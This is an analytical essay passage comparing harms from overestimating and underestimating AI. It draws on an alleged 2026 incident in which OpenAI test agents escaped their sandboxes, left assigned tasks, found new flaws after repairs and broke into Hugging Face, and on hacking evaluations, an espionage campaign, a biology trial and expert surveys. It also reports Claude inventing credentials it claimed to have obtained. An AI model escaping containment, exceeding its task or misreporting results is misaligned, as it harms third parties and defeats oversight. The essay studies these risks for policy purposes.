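OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things that no human directed. On this account, people had underestimated what AI could do.

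The California Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in November, gives a different account. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. If so, the company's mistake was to trust its containment or to accept a risk it understood.

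The safety of the test depended on at least four things, and each failed in a different way.

| What the test depended on | What happened | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could not leave their sandboxes | They reached the internet and other companies' systems | Underestimated capability |
| Agents would keep to their assigned tasks | About 700 joined an attack outside those tasks | Overestimated reliability |
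| The repairs of early July would hold | Agents found new flaws within days | Overestimated containment |
| Staff would stop a dangerous run | They investigated an alert on June 27 and let the run continue | Overestimated human oversight |

The harm depended on both of the first two errors. The agents would have harmed nobody if they had kept to their tasks, and they probably would never have left the sandbox if they had only had the skills of agents from a few years earlier. Both those who fear that people trust AI too much and those who fear that people dismiss its abilities can therefore cite this case.

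Cases where people trusted containment too much are harder to assign to either side. A sandbox is ordinary software, so trusting it too much isn't the same as trusting AI too much. But whether a sandbox is strong enough depends on how capable the AI inside it is. When OpenAI restarted the tests after its repairs, it in effect bet that the agents wouldn't find a second way out, which was partly a bet about their ability.

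People within OpenAI may have had different estimates of what its agents could do. The team that saw the messages in May had evidence that the leaders handling the July outage didn't appreciate. Underestimation plausibly explains why the company didn't act in May. It is a less plausible explanation by July 7, because responders had just seen agents take control of an internal service. The restart looks more like a result of overconfidence in a repair.

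If California is right that OpenAI knew the danger, a more accurate estimate wouldn't have prevented the attack. OpenAI would resemble the developer in the earlier safeguard example, who judges the probability of disaster correctly but leaves out the safeguard because most of the damage would fall on strangers. The case would then support making developers pay for the harm they cause, but it wouldn't support either side of this debate.

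The lawsuit is unresolved, and the two sides disagree about basic facts. California alleges that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. In its report, OpenAI says that its own alert on July 19 started the inquiry and that it then contacted Hugging Face. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but we can infer little about severity from that number without details of each case.

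Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court order against unfair practices, compensation for losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That complaint may be fair, but it makes the attack sound less surprising.

OpenAI also concluded that it could have caught the agents. It had tools that monitor agents' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That might not have been enough, since staff had let the run continue after the alert in June. The company has since paused some training, and it now expects staff to halt an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a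 severe alert is false.

### Hacking tests from April to December 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

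The hardest was Zero Energy. Its design had been through a security review and contained no deliberate way in, according to the abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so a model would have to find a weakness that the designers hadn't noticed. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took five hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

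In July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, OpenAI's public models couldn't break into a reasonably secure network by themselves, as far as this test can show. By December 1, the company's newer models could. A business that reviewed its defences in July and planned its next review for a year later would have relied on an outdated judgement for more than half of that year.

The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) also reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute. Its staff are government specialists who had seen a model beat their previous test only months before, so their surprise is better evidence of underestimation than a layperson's would be. The National Cyber Security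 Centre now wants organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Two results don't establish a rate of progress, because The Last Ones and Zero Energy differ in more than difficulty. The institute also hadn't yet tested other companies' leading models on Zero Energy, so one of them might have been able to solve it earlier.

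### How tests understate ability

Elicitation, or getting a model to show its full ability, takes clear instructions, suitable tools, and enough time and attempts. Without them, the model looks weaker than it is.

*CyberSecEval 2*, a 2024 paper from researchers at Meta, tested whether language models could exploit flaws in small programs. The models did poorly, and the paper concluded that in their current state they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. Two months later, Google's *Project Naptime* (2024) retested models of the same generation, giving them room to reason, tools that human security researchers use, and repeated attempts. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on one group of tests and from 24% to 76% on another. Meta's scores had therefore understated what the models could do, although its researchers may still have been right about hacking in 2024, since the test programs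 were much simpler than real software.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time. An evaluator who runs it 12 times has a 54% chance of seeing no successes, and might report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who runs it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. At $50 per attempt, the estimated cost of the quickest Zero Energy run, 100 attempts would cost $5,000, much less than a criminal might earn from a large company.

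OpenAI found that the more reasoning it allowed its agents, the more likely they were to find and use the unauthorised message board. A cheaper, shorter version of the same test might have shown almost none of this behaviour.

ExploitGym was also designed to score agents working alone, so its scores could not have shown what the group achieved together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. If all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, a perfect hacker would score only 78% on ExploitGym, which a reader could easily mistake for a limit on the hacker's ability.

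### How tests overstate ability

The Zero Energy result probably overstates what an ordinary criminal could do. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, but a criminal using the public version would first have to get past those safeguards. As Thesis9 points out, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Defenders could change the result a great deal. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack that takes 5.3 hours, the time of the quickest run, would finish before being shut out 57% of the time. With a 40% chance each hour, that falls to 7%, but the simulation would record a success in either case.

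The break-in at Hugging Face is a partial answer to this objection, because the target was a real company with real defences. Its staff stopped the attack only after the agents had gained administrator-level access. But the attack used hundreds of agents and far more computing time than most criminals could afford, and credentials that people had exposed made it easier.

### An espionage campaign and its doubters

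In September 2025 Anthropic detected spies using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations around the world. In a November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the company attributed the attacks to a group backed by the Chinese state. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got into a few of their targets.

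When spies used Claude, it sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The spies therefore had to check its claims, as lawyers have to check its citations. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

Several experts doubted the report. The security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much out of models that gave everybody else refusals and nonsense. Others complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for outsiders to verify its account. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that people who wanted regulation to shut out their competitors were manipulating him.

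Later tests can't show what Claude did in 2025, so the doubters may be right that Anthropic exaggerated. The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret, since a few human decisions can matter more than thousands of automated steps. But Tentler's difficulties with 2025 models would have been a poor guide to the following year, when agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. LeCun's charge concerned motives, and a company can want rules that hurt its rivals while telling the truth about what its product can do.

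The Brookings commentary of July 2025 also gave the "glitchy" behaviour of AI agents as a reason for reassurance. The agents of July 2026 were still glitchy, which made them less efficient but not harmless. They came into conflict over shared servers, and they attacked a company to get around a check that didn't exist.

Some dismissals have held up better. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger. When OpenAI released the full model nine months later, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

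### Novices in a biology laboratory

The strongest evidence against a feared AI ability comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either leading AI models and the internet, or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

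This trial deserves more weight than a written test because people had to carry out the work themselves. In the 2025 *Virology Capabilities Test*, OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered about 44% of difficult questions on laboratory problems, while expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities. Someone who inferred from such scores that a chatbot could turn a novice into a virologist would have overestimated its practical help. Practical skill may be the obstacle, since a novice can read a correct instruction and still contaminate a sample.

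In 2025, some companies added safeguards in case their models could help novices develop biological weapons. The trial found no sign that this danger existed yet for the tasks and novices it tested, so the companies probably overestimated it.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from AI. Only nine people completed the core set of tasks, four with AI and five without, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference could also be due to chance. A combined analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

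The trial also tested only novices. Trained biologists already have the practical skills and might gain more from advice. The models the novices used are now more than a year old. Models improved a lot on the hacking tests in less time than that, but progress in hacking doesn't establish progress in laboratory work. An agent can try thousands of attacks on a computer in a day, while a cell culture takes days to grow and needs a person to look after it. Only a new trial can show whether current models help novices more.

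### Harm so far

These cases have caused much less harm than they show to be possible.

| Case | Known harm | What it shows to be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Stolen code, credentials and some private data, and the cost of repairs | Agents attacking a company without human instruction |
| Espionage campaign | Intrusions into a small number of organisations | A few spies running many attacks at once |
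| Zero Energy | None, because the network was simulated | AI taking over a secured company network alone |
| Biology trial | None | No clear help to novices from mid-2025 models |

None of these cases is known to have killed or injured anyone, while the incidents of overreliance include a fatal car crash and wrongful arrests. Overestimation has therefore caused more recorded injury than underestimation. California alleges further attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. If a court confirms this, the known harm will grow but still consist mainly of intrusions and lost privacy.

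The attack on Hugging Face also did some indirect good, because OpenAI reported the flaws in the software service to its maker, which could then repair them for other customers. An estimate of the incident's net harm should account for the attacks that these repairs prevent.

However, harm from AI hacking is easy to miss. A successful intruder has no reason to reveal that AI did the work, and the victim may never find out. Hugging Face and OpenAI realised they were investigating the same attack because the same stolen credentials turned up in both inquiries, but a criminal who used AI agents would not have shared such evidence with the victim.

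## Surveys of experts on which risk is larger

Incident records leave out attacks that nobody traces to AI and harms that haven't happened yet. Researchers have therefore asked experts what they expect. The main surveys didn't ask whether overestimating AI is worse than underestimating it, so the experts' answers are only indirect evidence on that question.

### AI researchers on hype

Smith's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) describes a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) on where the field's research is heading. One chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, discusses how researchers should challenge exaggerated claims about AI. Of the 475 respondents to the report's survey, 36% (about 171) chose to answer the questions on this subject, and 79% of those disagreed that the current perception of AI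 capabilities matches the reality.

The statement didn't specify whose perception it meant or whether that perception was too high or too low, so a researcher who thought the public underrated AI should also have disagreed. The chapter concludes that respondents found the perception "overblown", which is probably right for most of them, because 78% also wanted a community effort to counter hype by checking claims about AI.

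The survey also found that 90% of respondents thought the mismatch was hindering research: 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research, 12% that theoretical work was suffering, and 4% that fewer students were interested in academic research. But the question was "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", which assumes both a mismatch and a harm. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11% named a harm from the mismatch without having said that a mismatch existed. Damage to research is also a small part of the harm that overestimation could cause, since it could also affect patients, voters or companies.

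People who worry about hype were also more likely to choose these questions, as the chapter acknowledges. The 79% amounts to only 28% of all 475 respondents. If everyone who skipped the questions also disagreed with the statement, the true share would be 92%.

The chapter's historical examples are more informative about harm. Overestimating AI diverted social scientists' effort into studying what other work truck drivers could do once self-driving trucks took their jobs, but the trucks didn't arrive when people had predicted. The chapter also cites the historian Thomas Haigh, who argues that a collapse of hype caused the "AI winter" of the late 1980s, when funding dried up. Overestimation can therefore lead to underestimation later, if disappointed funders give up on methods that would have worked.

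The researchers gave their answers before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, when no AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Public expectations may have risen since then too, so the gap could have grown or shrunk.

### How the Delphi study worked

The most detailed survey of expected harm is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September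 to November 2025.

The experts considered 24 risks, such as loss of privacy, fraud and environmental harm, but rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts.

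The scale covered ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, gives the full definitions, and three of them appear here in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
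| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A catastrophe in this study therefore doesn't have to kill anyone. A 20% chance of catastrophe could mean a 1% chance of a million deaths and a 19% chance of a $100 billion loss.

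### What the experts expected

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether or not anyone intends it. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI for weapons or hacking.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
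|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity. The experts still gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with pragmatic mitigations.

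All the experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Overreliance came eighth, 12 places higher than in the severity ranking. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more salient to people outside their own field, or that the severity scale may miss part of what worries experts. The two rankings also came from different groups, because any expert could name overreliance as a top concern, but only those who said they knew about it, 111 at the start, could rate its severity.

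The study's categories don't correspond to overestimating competence and underestimating capability, so its results don't directly show which is the larger risk. They appear to favour the view that underestimation is, because dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, for which people may be unprepared, ranked near the top and overreliance ranked near the bottom.

### Dangerous but not underestimated

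An ability can be dangerous even if everyone judges it correctly. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack because it already suspected they were good at it. If a government knows what a model can do and uses it to attack a power grid, the damage belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, even if nobody underestimated the model.

Underestimation adds only the harm that better-informed people would have prevented. The study's two scenarios give a rough idea of how much that could be. The experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would reduce the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points, from 21.5% to 12%. If companies and governments would all take these measures once they understood the danger, underestimation would account for those ten points but not the remaining 12. If half of the measures were missing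 because of cost or competition, it would account for only about five. More drastic measures might prevent more harm, but the experts didn't rate them.

The remaining 12% may also include overestimation. A developer might know that its model can hack but overestimate how reliably it will stay within its instructions, as OpenAI may have done. The study has a separate category for AI that pursues goals that conflict with people's, and such an AI does harm partly because someone believed it would behave.

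### Overestimation under other names

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* spreads harm from overestimation over several categories. "False information" means inaccurate statements that an AI system produces inadvertently, which cause harm when people believe them and act on them. "Lack of capability or robustness" means AI failing to perform reliably, especially in critical applications. A system can fail in a critical application only if somebody has deployed it there, often believing it was ready. "Competitive dynamics", which tied for the highest severity, is partly about premature deployment, because its definition includes companies racing to release "unsafe and error-prone systems".

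The overreliance category also includes problems other than overestimation, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Someone may know that a chatbot understands nothing and still feel unable to do without it.

Dividing one kind of harm among several categories can change its rank. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 12.8% for false information, as in the study, 10% for lack of robustness and 8% for overreliance. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

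1 − (0.872 × 0.90 × 0.92) = 0.278

The three categories for overestimation add up to 27.8%, more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. But if all three describe the same possible disasters, their combined chance could be as low as 12.8%. The categories for underestimation could also overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The combined chance of those two could be anywhere from 21.5% to 42.5%.

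Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up the risks in this way, because they didn't ask about combinations and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%, but the experts didn't give that estimate.

### Slow harms on a five-point scale

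The severity ranking treats the five levels as evenly spaced. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that a risk's average severity is:

S = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

where p₁ is the probability of negligible harm, p₂ of minor harm, and so on. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, with up to 99 casualties. Another has a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of killing more than a million people. Both have an average severity of 3, yet the second has an expected toll of over 500,000 deaths. This average isn't risk in the sense of probability times the size of the harm, so it can't show by how much one error outweighs the other.

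The scale's even spacing tends to hide the importance of rare disasters, which could make underestimation look less serious than it is. But other features of the scale may make overestimation look less serious too. An attack that shuts down the power in several countries clearly counts as catastrophic, but no level of the scale describes millions of people slowly losing the habit of checking what they read, so an expert has to decide how much money, health or democracy is lost as a result. One expert in the study wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which makes it hard to reverse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine reaching the thresholds through security failures than through gradual social change.

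Slow harms can also add up. If 200 million people each lost $100 a year by following bad AI advice, the total would reach $100 billion in five years. The experts may have differed on whether accumulated losses like these count as a catastrophe or whether only a single event does. One put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years, and argued that losses from AI-enabled scams had already exceeded it.

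Other comments on overreliance resemble the experimental evidence. One expert said that generative AI is nearly always accurate, so people gradually lose their suspicion and then trust it when it makes a big error. Another stood by earlier estimates of harm, citing the lawyers who had filed invented cases, and said one such incident could easily cost $10,000. That amount is the boundary between negligible and minor harm on the study's scale. Overreliance could therefore be extremely common and still get a low severity rating if each expert thought about one incident at a time.

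### Who the experts were

Experts who study a danger may exaggerate it, and people who doubt it are less likely to study it. In the Delphi study, only experts who said they knew about a risk rated its severity, so the ratings for dangerous capabilities and overreliance came from the people who study each. If people who study dangerous capabilities are generally more pessimistic, their pessimism accounts for part of the difference between the two ratings.

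The experts also weren't a random sample. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers can trace, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other experts volunteered. Only nine experts worked at a leading AI company, and 79% of the experts who gave a region lived in Europe or North America.

An average can also hide how much people disagree. About 120 experts said they knew about dangerous capabilities. If 100 of them had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other 20 at 79%, the average would have been 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts did disagree sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% measures how much the average might have varied with a different set of similar experts, not how close the experts were to the truth.

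Skilled forecasters usually give lower estimates. Participants in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but there a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths instead of one million. On a question closer to the study's definition, estimates from the experts and a public forecasting site were within a factor of ten of each other. That is still a wide margin. The earlier safeguard, which would prevent $800 million of damage from a disaster, is worth up to $172 million if the chance of the disaster is 21.5%, but only about $17 million if the chance is 2.15%.

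The two groups' forecasting records don't settle which is right. Superforecasters have the better general record, but they predicted AI's test results less accurately than specialists did, and predicting test results well doesn't show that specialists can predict disasters. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the researchers were not saying "these things are definitely going to happen". He presented the results as a guide to what deserves attention now.

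The study closed in November 2025, about eight months before the attack on Hugging Face and a year before an AI system took over the UK's hardest simulated company network. The experts might rate dangerous capabilities higher today. They might also rate overreliance higher, since far more people and companies now leave work to AI.

### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The experts also rated AI users and members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks, but they assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated health care four out of five for vulnerability to overreliance, because medical errors can injure patients immediately.

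Whose estimates matter most depends partly on how many people an error affects. A user who trusts a chatbot too much mainly harms herself or the people she serves, while a developer who misjudges the same chatbot exposes every user to harm. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene. Another disagreed about overreliance and put the responsibility on the organisations that buy AI, arguing that they can ignore even effective safeguards and have incentives to do so.

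Developers and governments could judge a danger correctly and still do too little about it, so the ratings don't show that these groups make the worse errors.

### What short-term events could settle

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested whether experts disagree because they expect different things in the next few years. If they do, time will show who was right. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100.

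| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The figures are medians. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought. Both groups were almost equally confident that it would arrive this century, so doubts about AI's future abilities can't explain why the sceptics dismissed the danger. The sceptics expected the world to change more slowly, thought that killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and had more faith in society's response.

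The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one worried person and one sceptic, the answer would narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

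That is a small effect because a question can change people's minds only as much as they haven't already allowed for. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a worried person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her current estimate has to be the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

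(0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%) = 25%

The event would change her mind a great deal, but she doesn't expect it to happen. By 2030, she will most likely be slightly more worried than before. A question like this is among the most useful the participants found, because for at least half of them the best question was only 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would occur.

Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes, so much of the evidence about test scores and productivity would have done little to bring these two groups together. The sceptics gave more weight to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theory. The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of event they had in mind, although breaking into servers is not the same as being able to survive without human help. Participants also said they would learn a lot from whether their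 own peers changed their minds. That could leave everyone in a group waiting for the others to change their minds first, as in Yudkowsky's story of the smoke-filled room.

This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't describe experts in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement referred the members of the worried group. The main question was also about 2100, not the next five years. But the result suggests that five quiet years wouldn't persuade worried experts that they had overestimated AI, and a bad accident might not persuade all the sceptics that they had underestimated it.

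The disagreement may matter less for policy than it appears from the numbers. One sceptic argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying just as they would to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. This argument is stronger for cheap safeguards than for very expensive ones.

### Public concern

The Pew Research Center asked the public and experts the same questions in 2024 and compared their answers in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Pew also found that 51% of the adults and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI.

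The experts Pew surveyed sound far more optimistic about AI than those in the Delphi study. Pew found its experts through AI conferences, whereas the Delphi study looked for people who work on AI's risks, so survey results depend heavily on which experts are asked. The two results are compatible, though, because a researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a one in five chance of catastrophe.

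An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. People could agree with that for opposite reasons. A nurse might think her managers overestimate AI because her hospital has bought diagnostic software that isn't ready, while a network engineer might think his managers underestimate it because it finds flaws faster than his company can repair them. Both would give the poll the same answer. To tell them apart, pollsters would have to ask what people expect AI to get right or wrong, then compare the answers with what AI does.

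## Measures against each error, and whether they conflict

The nurse who thinks her managers overestimate AI would want doctors to check its answers, while the network engineer who thinks his managers underestimate it would want stronger defences. Trying to correct one error could encourage the other. Doctors who hear many warnings about AI's mistakes may start to ignore its correct diagnoses, and managers who hear how well AI can hack may assume that it does everything else well. Researchers have tested some of these effects, mostly on individual users.

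### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a problem before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by having them decide on their own first. A Harvard experiment tested several such designs by showing people pictures of meals and asking them to choose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The researchers made a quarter of the AI's suggestions wrong. People followed these wrong suggestions 64% of the time when the AI simply explained its suggestions, and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing.

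On those questions, people picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with cognitive forcing and 8% with explanations. People without AI got 49% right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost with explanations. Accuracy over all the questions was almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% with explanations. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% with forcing and 72% with explanations. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that forcing made people doubt some good advice as well as bad.

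Participants also disliked the extra work, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. One expert quoted there thinks that doctors and lawyers may put up with such obstacles, but that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort.

Forcing doesn't always work, even for serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link to the court ruling that a chatbot cites might therefore help a lawyer more than a long explanation of why the ruling is relevant.

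Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer tasks. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. The abstract recommends the questions about assumptions. People who answered only those questions overrelied on the AI significantly less than the "what if" group, but not significantly less than the group that answered both, and no design differed significantly from having no questions. Users also thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that relied on customers' opinions might have picked the worse design.

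Paying for accuracy also helped somewhat in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

### Whether warnings cause underuse

The most direct test of whether warnings make people ignore good advice is *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admissions test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They gave their own answer, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice equally often, and changed its form for three of the four groups:

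- One group saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information".
- Another saw the words that the model was unsure about highlighted in red or pink.
- A third got the reasoning without the final answer, and had to work that out.

The table gives results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last two columns show the calculated share of these cases in which people would follow correct advice or reject wrong advice.

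| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions if half of the advice is right | Correct decisions if 90% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

The disclaimer helped with both kinds of advice, although the improvement with right advice could be due to chance. With the other two designs, people rejected significantly more wrong advice but also seem to have followed less right advice. This trade-off gets worse as AI improves. On these figures, highlighting helps only if the AI is right in fewer than about 56% of the cases where it and the user disagree. At 90%, highlighting leads to 11 more bad decisions per 100. The drop in following right advice wasn't statistically significant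 for the logic questions, so the 56% threshold is uncertain.

The estimation task gives firmer evidence of underuse. When the advice left out the final number, the share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, apparently because many decided the arithmetic wasn't worth the effort.

So a warning doesn't have to cause underuse, but the disclaimer may not keep working. Each participant saw it only four times, and the researchers expect people to stop noticing a message that appears under every answer. The disclaimer also didn't significantly raise the share of logic questions participants answered correctly.

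General instructions to be sceptical have done worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran four experiments in which 131 people classified images, such as real and fake photographs, with advice that became less accurate partway through. Participants told to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions. Trust in the advice rose in both groups after its quality fell, so people seem not to have noticed the decline.

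### Training in AI literacy

Lessons about how AI works are supposed to help people judge it for themselves. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some Estonian high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, and gave others only a short introduction. All the students then decided whether to use ChatGPT's answers to eight mathematical puzzles. Half of the answers were wrong.

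Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% for the others. Over eight puzzles, they accepted about 0.3 fewer wrong answers and rejected about 0.7 more right ones.

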